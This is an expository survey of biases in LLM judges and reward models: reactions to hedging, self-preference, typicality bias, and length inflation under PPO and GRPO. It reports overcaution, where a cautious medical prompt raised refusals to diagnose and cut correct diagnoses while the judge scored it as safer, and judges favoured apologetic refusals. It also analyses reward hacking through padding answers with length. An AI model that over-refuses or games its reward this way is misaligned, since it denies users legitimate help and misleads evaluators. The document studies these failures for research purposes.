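A penalty for hedging may also affect some languages more than others. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that 59% of GPT-4o's expressions of certainty or doubt in Japanese were hedges, while in Mandarin 80% were expressions of strong confidence. A judge that deducted the same amount for every hedge would put the Japanese answers at a disadvantage. EMBER covers only English, so it can't show whether judges do this.

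### Apologies and refusals in safety grading

Safety judges often evaluate harmless refusals that begin with an apology, and they can treat the apology itself as a refusal. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) added "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" to the start of answers that were otherwise unchanged. After the apology, one of these answers supplied tweets promoting a conspiracy theory. The researchers had 11 judges choose which version was safer, with ties allowed. The correct verdict was a tie, since both versions contained the same harmful content.

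Nine judges strongly favoured the apology. Their bias scores, calculated in the same way as for length, ranged from +0.39 to +0.97. GPT-4 Turbo had the highest score, and GPT-4o scored +0.83. Command R Plus was nearly neutral (−0.02), and Command R preferred the version without the apology (−0.49).

The effect was smaller in realistic comparisons between two models' answers, where adding the apology to all of one model's answers raised its win rate by up to 15 points. Rewording the answers to make them longer changed win rates by less than 2.5 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the preference for apologies.

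Judges can also overrate real refusals. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that LLM judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favourably than human users did. There was no such gap for technical refusals, such as "I can't answer because I lack real-time data".

The evidence that judges reward added caveats is anecdotal. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a Telugu request for ways to run a deepfake advertising campaign without the permission of the person shown. One model gave step-by-step instructions and ended with a short section on ethics. The judge accepted the answer and cited that section as a reason. A single case can't show how often this happens, or whether the judge would have rejected the answer without the caveat.

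### A medical rubric that rewards caution

A rubric can also reward refusal by counting it as safe. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) measured effects that this can hide. Four models answered medical questions, many of which lacked important information, under two prompts. The first asked only for an accurate and safe answer. The second told the model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, and to avoid a definite diagnosis if the evidence was insufficient. GPT-5.4-nano then judged whether each answer was unsafely overconfident.

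The cautious prompt halved the share of answers that the judge called unsafe, from 49.3% to 24.7%. But on cases with enough information for a diagnosis, correct diagnoses fell from 80.3% to 50.3%, and refusals to diagnose rose from 12.7% to 46.4%. The rubric counted these refusals as safe, so the safety score could not reflect the drop in correct diagnoses.

With the cautious prompt, the share of correct diagnoses fell by 2 percentage points for GPT-5.5 and from 75% to 17% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The judge's safety score rose by 19 points for GPT-5.5 and 30 for Gemini, so a developer choosing prompts by that score alone would have picked the cautious one for both models. Another LLM counted the correct diagnoses, and clinicians have not checked its counts.

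The judge, GPT-5.4-nano, also labeled too many answers unsafe. When Claude Sonnet 5 graded the same answers, the measured improvement was 13.1 points instead of 24.7. Physicians reviewed 46 answers that GPT-5.4-nano had labeled unsafe and Sonnet had labeled safe, and they agreed with Sonnet on all of them. In another sample, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45% of the safe ones.

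When the models used the same headings but were told to commit to an answer, the judge called 79.8% of the answers unsafe, so it was not simply rewarding cautious-looking headings. In a sample of answers that changed from unsafe to safe, most asked for specific missing data or explicitly declined to diagnose, and vague hedging was rare. The study is therefore good evidence that a rubric can reward excessive refusal, but not that it makes judges favour blanket hedging.

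Evidence for blanket hedging is limited to individual cases and precautions. *InfiMed-ORBIT* (2025), which trains a medical model on rubrics, gives an example rubric for a question about saffron tea for mild depression. It deducts 10 points for claiming that the tea works as well as antidepressants, and awards 8 for explaining that it isn't a sufficient treatment and 6 for recommending a healthcare professional. The first two criteria depend on what the answer says about the tea, but a model could earn the last 6 points by adding the same advice to every answer, though the example doesn't show that the model did this.

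*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training image-captioning models, includes a safeguard against excessive hedging. A caption of typical length can contain one to three hedges, such as "probably" or "maybe", without penalty. Each further hedge multiplies the reward by about 0.905.

### One answer worded three ways

A proper scoring rule rewards honest statements of uncertainty, unlike a fixed penalty or bonus for hedging. It compares a stated probability with the outcome, and its expected penalty is lowest when that probability matches the model's own estimate. A common example is the Brier score, (q − y)², for which lower is better. Here q is the stated probability that the answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

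Suppose a model is 70% sure that Melbourne hosted the 1956 Summer Olympics. Its expected Brier score is

0.7(1 − q)² + 0.3q² = (q − 0.7)² + 0.21,

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Now suppose that readers take three wordings of the answer to mean 95%, 70% and 40%. An invented judge gives any plausible answer 10 points and multiplies the score by 0.905 for each hedge, as in ClaimDiff-RL but with no free allowance.

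| Wording | Stated probability | Brier score if right | Brier score if wrong | Expected Brier score | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Melbourne." | 95% | 0.0025 | 0.9025 | 0.2725 | 10.0 |
| "It's probably Melbourne." | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 9.05 |
| "Maybe it's Melbourne, but I could be wrong." | 40% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 8.19 |

"Probably" gets the best Brier score, but the judge gives its highest score to the flat statement. If the model were only 30% sure, the third wording would get the best Brier score, while the judge's scores would stay the same. If the judge gave a bonus for each hedge instead of a penalty, the third wording would always get its highest score, even if the model were certain.

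A similar calculation shows when a model should decline to answer. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering has a positive expected reward only if the model's confidence is above λ/(1 + λ). At 70% confidence, the expected reward for answering is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 when λ = 1, so the model should answer. When λ = 3, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so the model should decline.

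When λ = 0, there is no penalty for guessing, so the model should always answer. Most leading benchmarks work this way. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reviewed the tests on several popular leaderboards and found that only WildBench gave any credit for expressing uncertainty, and that credit was minimal. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2026) argues that such scoring encourages models to guess.

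Both remedies require knowing which answers are right, which a reference-free judge can only estimate. Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) show in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* that errors in correctness labels can distort even a proper scoring rule. They used exact matching against reference answers to choose between ways of adjusting a model's stated confidence. The matching rejected 42% of the correct answers, and each such error favoured whichever method had stated lower confidence. The chosen methods' Brier scores were 0.239 better than those of the model's unadjusted confidence when measured with the faulty labels, but 0.103 worse when measured with human labels. On a second set of questions, they were only 0.017 worse with human labels, a difference that could be due to chance.

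## Preference for familiar and predictable text

A judge can favour an answer because its wording is close to what a language model would have written. Readers might call such wording bland, but blandness is hard to measure, so researchers measure the probability a language model assigns to each word. Several studies have found that both LLM judges and the people whose ratings train reward models prefer probable wording.

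### Perplexity

The usual measure of predictability is perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the text before it. If the T tokens of a text have probabilities p₁ to p_T, then

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln p_T) / T).

Suppose a model has read "She opened the" and two writers continue the sentence (the probabilities are invented):

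- "door and left" has word probabilities of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.2. Their product is 0.04 and its cube root is 0.34, so the perplexity is 1/0.34, or about 2.9.
- "letter and wept" has word probabilities of 0.05, 0.4 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0002, and the perplexity is about 17.

Both continuations are good English, but the first is more predictable. A perplexity of 2.9 corresponds to a choice among about three equally likely words at each step. Perplexity depends on the model that supplies the probabilities, and a text usually has a lower perplexity for the model that wrote it.

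### Self-preference

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, or that of closely related models, beyond what quality justifies. A judge may often pick its own answers because they are better, so a test for self-preference needs an independent measure of quality.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and judge the summaries, and compared the models' preferences with people's. People preferred GPT-4's summaries to GPT-3.5's 57% of the time and to Llama 2's 63% of the time, but GPT-4 preferred its own much more strongly. GPT-4 could also identify its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, self-preference rose or fell accordingly, which suggested that models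 favour their own text because they recognise it.

*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) tested a simpler explanation, that judges prefer familiar wording, using votes from Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 agreed with the voters 94.5% of the time when they had preferred its answer, but only 42.5% when they had preferred the other one. Part of this gap may come from the votes. People chose GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 comparisons, so some of the other 278 votes could reflect mistakes or unusual tastes, and a fair judge would disagree with those too.

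The study covered six open models because perplexities were not available from GPT-4. Most of the models favoured the answer with the lower perplexity, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. For most of the models, having written the answer themselves made little difference to this preference.

### Separating self-preference from poor judgement

A judge may also pick its own bad answer because it can't tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) controlled for this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* They took cases where the judge's own answer was the worse of two and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse. If the judge picked its own answer only because it couldn't tell which was better, it should pick the replacement just as often.

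On AlpacaEval, the smallest Qwen 2.5 model chose its own worse answer with an average probability of 49.8%. It chose the answers substituted for its own at almost the same rate, so it was a poor judge rather than a biased one. The 32-billion-parameter version did prefer its own work. It chose its own worse answer with an average probability of only 22.3%, but this was 11.9 percentage points higher than for the substitutes.

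Across 37,448 comparisons, this confusion accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods would have measured. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the news summary experiment, GPT-4 was less likely to vote for its own worse summaries than for other models' worse ones. That result is based on only 59 summaries from one news collection and 104 from another, and GPT-5 decided which were worse.

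Other studies compare a judge with other judges. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) uses three LLMs as the standard of quality and finds that the style of the answers and the judge's own training data both affect self-preference. *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the score each of ten models gave itself with the average score from the others. On one benchmark, the models' scores for themselves ranged from 38% below that average for GPT-4o to 90% above it for GLM-4-flash. Such comparisons can show that a judge favours its own answers, but they can't detect a preference for predictable text that all the judges share.

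### Family resemblance

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether judges favour answers from models in their own family. Older open models from four families compared answers to 194 requests, and no model judged its own answers. In the table, support is the average result of an answer's comparisons, counting a win as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0.

| Family that wrote the answers | Support from the same family's judge | Average support from the other three judges |
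|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 |

Comparing how much different judges support the same answers keeps answer quality from distorting the measured bias. By this method, Qwen and Yi both favor their own families by 7.6 points, and the average over the four families is 6.7 points. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others makes Qwen look strongly biased (+0.160) and Yi look neutral (−0.004), mainly because Qwen's answers were good and Yi's were weak.

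The bias did not shrink when the researchers added human verdicts to the analysis, so differences in quality are unlikely to explain it. The true bias may even be larger than the estimate, because the researchers counted a verdict as a tie if it changed when the answers swapped places. This hides any family preference in those verdicts, which made up more than half of the total.

Predictability explains much more of judges' preference for text from their own model family. The measured average log-probabilities correspond to a perplexity of about 2 for text from the judge's own family and about 4 for text from other families. Controlling for this difference reduced the estimated effect of belonging to the same family by 61%. This is a correlation, and the perplexities cover only the first 400 characters of each answer, but it agrees with Wataoka and colleagues' findings for individual models.

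In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models each choose 20 of 200 ready-made story ingredients, such as an event or a character, and then rate one another's selections from 1 to 7. The models wrote no prose, so no judge could respond to familiar phrasing.

Several judges still rated their own selections higher. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated its selections highly. Two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly everything the same one or two scores. Excluding them and adjusting for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge left an average self-preference of 0.003 points, practically zero. This would be expected if self-preference comes mainly from familiar wording, although choosing ingredients also differs from writing in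 other ways.

A bias returned when a judge was told who had made a selection. Selections labelled as the judge's own scored about 4.9 on average, and those labelled as another model's scored about 4.5, regardless of who actually made them. Removing model names from a test is therefore a sensible precaution, but it doesn't hide familiar phrasing.

### Typicality bias in human ratings

The preference for predictable text also appears in the human ratings that developers use to train reward models. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) calls this typicality bias and measures it on HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness.

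The researchers compared 6,874 pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair responded to the same request and had equal correctness ratings. A Bradley-Terry regression predicted which answer people had rated as more helpful from the difference in average log-probability per token. The probabilities came from base models, which are trained to predict text but not on human preferences. The coefficient, α, was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, both with a standard error of 0.07.

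Halving an answer's perplexity raises its average log-probability by ln 2, or 0.69. With α = 0.57, if one of two equally correct answers has half the perplexity of the other, it has a σ(0.57 × 0.69) ≈ 60% chance of getting the higher rating. In a second analysis, the researchers used all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for differences in correctness, and found somewhat lower coefficients, 0.46 and 0.49.

### How typicality bias narrows a model's output

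*Verbalized Sampling* also shows mathematically how such a bias can make a model repeat itself. Suppose the reward for an answer y to a request x is

r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_base(y | x),

where r_true is the answer's real value and π_base is its probability under the base model. Under training with a KL penalty of strength β, the ideal policy multiplies each answer's base probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The typicality term contributes e^((α/β) ln π_base), which is the base probability raised to the power α/β. The trained policy is therefore

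π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x)^γ · e^(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

When answers are equally good, the last factor is the same for each, so only the exponent γ changes their relative probabilities. Without typicality bias, γ is 1 and the trained model keeps the base model's variety. With any positive bias, γ is greater than 1, which shifts probability toward the answers that were already more likely. The table shows this for three equally good jokes.

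| Joke | Base model (γ = 1) | α equal to β (γ = 2) | α three times β (γ = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 78% | 94% |
| B | 30% | 20% | 6% |
| C | 10% | 2% | less than 0.1% |

The measured 0.57 can't be used directly in this formula, because the derivation uses the log-probability of a whole answer, while the regression used the average per token. For answers of equal length T, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βT). With β = 0.1 and answers of 200 tokens, that is only about 1.03, but it still has a large effect because whole answers differ enormously in probability. If one of two equally good answers has half the perplexity of the other, the bias multiplies its advantage by e^(0.57 × 0.69/0.1), or about 50. Real training may stop well short of this ideal.

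### Measured losses of variety

To measure variety, the researchers turned each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then calculated how much the answers to the same prompt differed. A score of 0% means the answers all have the same meaning. A 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model scored 22.5% before any fine-tuning and 5.3% after preference training.

Typicality bias in human preferences can't explain all of that loss of variety, because variety also fell earlier in training, when the model learned to imitate example answers and no one compared pairs of answers.

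*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested prompts for which a model should choose evenly among several options. More than 94% of calls gave the same option. In some cases, the gap in log-probability between options was over 14, a ratio of more than a million to one. The usual remedy is to raise the temperature, which makes unlikely outputs more common, but no temperature that providers allow could close such a gap.

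Lost variety can also make a model less useful for producing training data. GPT-4.1 wrote 1,000 mathematics questions, and the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on them. Its accuracy on three mathematics tests fell from 40.7% to 34.5% when GPT-4.1 wrote the questions one at a time, but rose to 45.5% when GPT-4.1 wrote five at a time and stated a probability for each.

This way of prompting, which gives *Verbalized Sampling* its name, also restored some variety in creative writing. Averaged across models, the variety score rose from 11.4% to 21.9% for poems, from 22.2% to 34.7% for stories and from 30.0% to 62.5% for jokes. Human raters also found the outputs more varied. But asking for five jokes at once, without probabilities, raised the joke score to 58.8%, so the stated probabilities added little there.

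### Judging creative writing

More variety is an improvement only if the writing stays good. In *Verbalized Sampling*, poems written with the new prompt scored about as well as those from other prompts. An LLM, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave those scores, while the human raters in the creative writing study scored only how much the texts differed. If Claude favours predictable writing, it may have underrated the more unusual poems, and the comparison can't show whether it did.

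Chae and colleagues also used only LLM judges, so their study shows that labels change the scores but not which scores an experienced reader would agree with. Expert readers would be especially useful here, because a phrase to which a language model assigns low probability may weaken instructions but improve a poem.

### Whether predictable text deserves its advantage

Predictable text is often easier to read, and a reader who wants a quick answer may rightly prefer it. The HelpSteer pairs had equal correctness ratings, but one answer could still be clearer than the other. Some of the measured α may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for clarity. Measuring how much would require pairs that readers had also rated equally clear.

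Ease of reading can mislead people too. *Verbalized Sampling* cites psychological research in which people judged text that was easy to process to be truer and better. A rater who can't check an answer may therefore rate it as more accurate than it is because it is smoothly worded, as can also happen with confident wording.

Readability also can't explain why a judge favours its own model family. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, the Yi judge supported Yi's answers more than the other judges did, although every judge read the same text. Several judges' preferences also followed perplexity more closely than human votes in Chatbot Arena did. If those votes reflect how much people value easy reading, those judges gave it too much weight.

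Readability also does not justify a loss of variety. *Verbalized Sampling* gives the example of a model that answers five requests for a joke about coffee with the same joke. Each copy is easy to read and may deserve a good score, but a judge that sees one answer at a time cannot penalize the repetition.

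## Length growth when training against a reward model

Training against a reward model that only slightly favours longer answers can make a model's answers much longer. The increase depends on how closely training follows the reward and how much the answers vary in length before training. Under simple assumptions the increase can be calculated exactly, and experiments since 2023 show where real training matches the calculation and where it doesn't.

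### From a small bonus to a large shift

Developers usually train a policy to earn a high reward while a KL penalty keeps it close to its starting point. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, write the goal as maximising

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the starting policy and π is the policy in training. The KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) over the answers that π writes. It is zero when the two policies are identical, and it grows as π favours answers that π₀ rarely gave.

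To find the best policy, write the reward r as β ln e^(r/β), and let Z be the sum of π₀(y | x) · e^(r/β) over all possible answers. The goal then becomes

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π₀ e^(r/β)/Z).

The first term does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the maximum comes when the second term is zero:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

This is the rule behind the earlier calculation for typicality bias.

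Now suppose that the reward is quality plus a small bonus for length, r = q + bL, where L is the number of tokens. Suppose also that, under the starting policy, quality and length are independent and normally distributed, and that length has mean μ and standard deviation σ. The factor e^(r/β) splits into e^(q/β) and e^(bL/β), and only the second affects length. The new distribution of length is therefore proportional to

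exp(−(L − μ)²/(2σ²) + bL/β),

and completing the square turns this into a constant times

exp(−(L − μ − bσ²/β)²/(2σ²)).

The new length distribution is the old bell curve with the same width, shifted toward longer answers by b·σ²/β. With b = 0.005 per token, σ = 100 tokens and β = 0.5, answers grow by 0.005 × 10,000/0.5 = 100 tokens on average. With β = 0.25, they grow by 200.

The same bonus is hard to see when the reward model compares two answers of similar length. If they are equally good and one is 20 tokens longer, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the longer one a 1/(1 + e^(−0.1)) chance of winning, or about 52.5%. But two answers chosen at random from this policy differ by 113 tokens on average, and the longer one wins about 63% of the time at equal quality. Training also divides the bonus by β, which doubles its effect when β is 0.5.

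A stronger KL penalty reduces length growth and quality improvement by the same factor, so doubling β halves both. If quality has a standard deviation of τ in units of reward, average quality rises by τ²/β, while the length bonus adds b²σ²/β to the average reward. Length therefore accounts for b²σ²/(b²σ² + τ²) of the total gain in reward, whatever the value of β. In the example bσ is 0.5, so if τ is also 0.5, half of the gain comes from length.

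Real training departs from these assumptions. It may stop long before reaching the best policy. Lengths are also not normally distributed, since they cannot be negative and developers cap them. For some distributions with a longer tail of long answers, the formula has no finite result, and only the cap would limit the growth.

Quality and length are rarely independent either. If all the quantities are still jointly normal, the shift in mean length becomes Cov(r, L)/β, where the covariance measures how much reward and length vary together among answers to the same request. Part of that covariance may reflect better quality, because longer answers can contain more useful information.

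Finally, the bonus for length may change as answers get longer. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, point out that strong training pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's own training data, where superficial features can dominate the score. They call this effect "optimization amplification".

### The skew in preference data

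A length bonus of this size is plausible, because the chosen answer is more often than not the longer one in the data that reward models learn from. Liu and colleagues examined 700,000 pairs from eight public sources and found that the chosen answer was longer in about 60%. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reports 58% for test pairs from a widely used Anthropic dataset.

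Even if the longer answers were usually better, such a skew lets a reward model use length as a shortcut for predicting the human choice. Zhao and colleagues built one on Qwen2.5-7B and found that it agreed with the human choice 80.7% of the time when people had chosen the longer answer and 56.9% when they had chosen the shorter one. A reward model built on Gemma 2 9B agreed 80.9% and 47.6% of the time, so it did worse than chance when people had chosen the shorter answer.

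Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, followed the skew from the data through the reward model to the finished policy. They used three sets of preferences:

- WebGPT, in which people compared answers to open-ended questions
- Stack, in which the preferred answer to a technical question is the one with more upvotes on the website StackExchange
- RLCD, in which a language model wrote both replies in a conversation, with instructions such as "generate unhelpful outputs" for the worse one

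The policies were Llama 7B models already trained to imitate example answers. The researchers trained them further with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time. PPO has the policy write answers, scores them, and adjusts the policy slightly to favour answers that earned higher rewards than a second network had predicted.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Correlation between reward and length | Average answer length, before → after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
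|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 tokens | 2.0% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 tokens | 53.4% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 tokens | 27.2% |

The correlations are averages over sets of eight answers to the same request. WebGPT had the smallest skew in its data but the highest correlation, so the skew alone doesn't determine how strongly a reward model will rely on length.

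Singhal and colleagues looked for the cause by tracking the reward model's confidence in each training pair. For most pairs, the difference in reward between the two answers stayed near zero throughout training, which suggests that the model learned little from them. The longer answer had won in most of the pairs the model ranked confidently and correctly, while the shorter answer had won in most of those it ranked confidently but incorrectly. When the real reasons for a preference are hard to learn, a weak cue that is easy to measure can determine most of the score.

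### How much of the gain was length

The last column of the table compares answers of similar length. The researchers sorted answers from before and after training into groups 20 tokens wide, measured the rise in reward within each group, and averaged those rises, weighting each group by its number of answers. On WebGPT, the average reward rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within the groups, so almost all of the improvement came from writing longer answers.

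This estimate is less reliable on WebGPT and Stack, where few answers after training were as short as those before it. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on policies trained with three times the KL penalty, whose answer lengths overlapped more. The share not due to length was then 15.1% on WebGPT, 56.5% on Stack and 19.1% on RLCD. The WebGPT share is less extreme than before but still small. Length probably mattered less on Stack because answers there were already close to the maximum length when training began.

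The researchers also replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length. It gave the highest reward to answers of a target length, between 120 and 250 tokens depending on the dataset, and less to answers further from it. A panel of simulated raters, built from OpenAI models, then compared the trained policy's answers with the starting policy's.

| Dataset | Win rate after training on the reward model | Win rate after training on length alone | Win rate of the longest of eight untrained answers |
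|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 63% | 64% | 52% |

Training on length alone did about as well as training on a model of human preferences. The simulated raters may favour long answers, as some LLM judges do, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT and RLCD, the longest of eight answers sampled from the model before this training was longer on average than the answers from the policy trained on length, yet it won less often.

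Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the difference. The easiest ways to lengthen an answer, such as repetition, are very unlikely under the starting policy, so the penalty discourages them and may steer the policy towards adding description. When they removed the penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD. Longer answers can therefore be better, and a policy may improve somewhat even if its reward measures only length. The experiment reflects worse on the reward models, which scored the whole text but by this measure did almost no better than length alone.

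The runs with a stronger KL penalty also allow a rough check of the formula, which predicts that tripling β should cut length growth to a third. On WebGPT, growth fell from 130 tokens to 20, more than predicted. But on Stack it fell only from 54 to 47, and on RLCD it rose slightly, from 35 to 38. The simple model evidently leaves out something important in those two cases, such as the length limit on Stack or the difference between a finite training run and the theoretical optimum. The policies trained with the stronger penalty won only 43 to 45% of comparisons with the normally trained ones.

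### Changing the preference data

If answers grow longer because the preferred answer in the training data is more often the longer one, balancing the data should help. Singhal and colleagues discarded pairs until preferred answers were as likely to be shorter by any given amount as longer by that amount. This worked well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09 and the trained policy's answers averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before training. Those answers also won 57% of comparisons with answers from the policy trained on the original data.

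Balancing worked less well on the other two datasets. On WebGPT, the new reward model picked the preferred answer only 52.6% of the time, down from 61.5% and barely better than chance, so it had apparently learned little besides length. On RLCD, the correlation was still 0.62 after balancing. A reward model can still learn about length from equal numbers of longer and shorter winners if the pairs in which the longer answer wins are easier to learn from.

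Liu and colleagues kept all the original pairs and added new ones in which one or both answers were written for a different request. An answer to the right request is always labeled better than an answer to the wrong one, and two answers to the wrong request are labeled a tie. Length and formatting can't predict these labels, so a model that relies on them makes mistakes and has to learn to use the request. The researchers kept only the added pairs that their original reward model judged badly, which brought the total to 2.4 million.

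Both reward models were then used on a version of Gemma 2 9B. In one test, each chose the best of several answers. In another, each model's choices were the training data for direct preference optimization. The length-controlled win rates come from AlpacaEval.

| Use of the reward model | Average length in characters, original → with added pairs | Length-controlled win rate, original → with added pairs |
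|---|---|---|
| Best of 8 | 3,072 → 1,770 | 36.9% → 47.7% |
| Best of 64 | 2,992 → 1,770 | 40.5% → 62.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 2,416 → 1,723 | 33.5% → 52.5% |

Although the answers were shorter, win rates rose in all three cases even without length control, for example from 41.1% to 43.3% after preference optimization. With the original reward model, choosing from 64 answers instead of 8 did not make the selected answers longer. But best-of-N selection can only pick from what the policy already writes, whereas training can keep moving the policy towards longer text.

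### GRPO and small differences in reward

Many developers now use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dispenses with PPO's second network. For each request, the policy writes a group of answers, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, give the formula for the result, called the advantage:

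advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. It limits the size of each update and can include a KL penalty.

Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify a tiny bias. Suppose four equally good answers have 300, 350, 400 and 450 tokens, and the reward includes a bonus of b per token. Their rewards differ from the group average by −75b, −25b, 25b and 75b, and the standard deviation is about 56b. The advantages are therefore −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34 for any positive b, whether it is a millionth of a point or a whole point. When the answers differ in quality, a small b matters little. But as a policy improves and its answers become more alike in quality, length can influence the advantages more.

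Li and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models, with reasoning mode off, on requests from Chatbot Arena users. They used a group size of eight and a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.001). After 400 steps of standard GRPO, the 8-billion-parameter model's average answer length on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult chat requests graded by an LLM judge, had grown from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

### Relative reward rescaling

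Their remedy, relative reward rescaling, reduces each reward according to the answer's length before GRPO calculates the advantages:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α · length / average length in the group).

Because each answer's length is compared with the group average, requests that need long answers can still get them. The formula multiplies the reward instead of subtracting a penalty from it, so a bad answer with a reward near zero gains almost nothing by being short. With a subtracted penalty, a policy can raise its score just by writing shorter answers, which can have serious side effects.

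The researchers chose the largest α that would almost never give a negative advantage to an average-length answer with the best reward in its group.

| Model | Training | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Tokens | Length-controlled AlpacaEval score | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | none | 66.6 | 1,139 | 40.1 | 737 |
| Qwen3-4B | standard GRPO | 85.8 | 2,374 | 33.9 | 1,993 |
| Qwen3-4B | with rescaling | 85.9 | 1,377 | 44.1 | 859 |
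| Qwen3-8B | none | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
| Qwen3-8B | standard GRPO | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Qwen3-8B | with rescaling | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

With rescaling, the larger model's Arena-Hard-Auto score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 while its answers stayed almost exactly the same length, so the improvement did not require the doubling in length seen under standard GRPO.

Standard GRPO raised the smaller model's Arena-Hard-Auto score by 19.2 points, but its length-controlled AlpacaEval score fell by 6.2. The Arena-Hard-Auto scores had no length control, so the judge may have rewarded the model for writing more. Length control can also underrate long answers, but that is less likely to explain the fall, since the rescaled version matched standard GRPO's Arena-Hard-Auto score with little more than half the tokens.

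The α that worked for chat was 0.00133. At that setting, an answer of twice the average length loses just 0.13% more of its reward than an average one. Such a small correction was probably enough because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Li and colleagues convert the reward model's score to a number between 0 and 1, based on how far it exceeds a reference answer's score. Once an answer is 6 points ahead, a seventh point adds only about 0.0016, close to the effect of halving a long answer. The correction therefore matters most when the answers already score very well, which fits the researchers' observation that answers got longer early in training and shorter later.

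Training can lengthen output even without a biased reward model. Li and colleagues also trained reasoning models on mathematics, with a reward based on checking the final answer. On one standard set of problems, GRPO increased the average output of a 7-billion-parameter model from 3,994 to 5,006 tokens and left its accuracy at 92.1%. The reward did not depend on length, but a longer chain of reasoning may slightly improve the chance of a right answer, and there was no penalty for extra tokens. Rescaling reduced the output to 1,764 tokens and raised accuracy to 94.0%. On a harder set, GRPO shortened the output even without rescaling.

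### Five reward models on concise and verbose solutions

The chat experiment used Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models in which Fein and colleagues measured a bias against hedging. They also tested whether these models favour long solutions to school mathematics problems. For each problem, Llama 3.1 8B wrote a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then expanded the correct one to an average of 477 words. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long.

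The last column of the table comes from a separate test on chat requests. It gives the average correlation between reward and length among 64 answers to the same request.

| Reward model | Concise correct solution preferred | Verbose correct solution preferred | Correlation with length in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +0.168 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | +0.088 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | +0.065 |
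| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −0.061 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | +0.134 |

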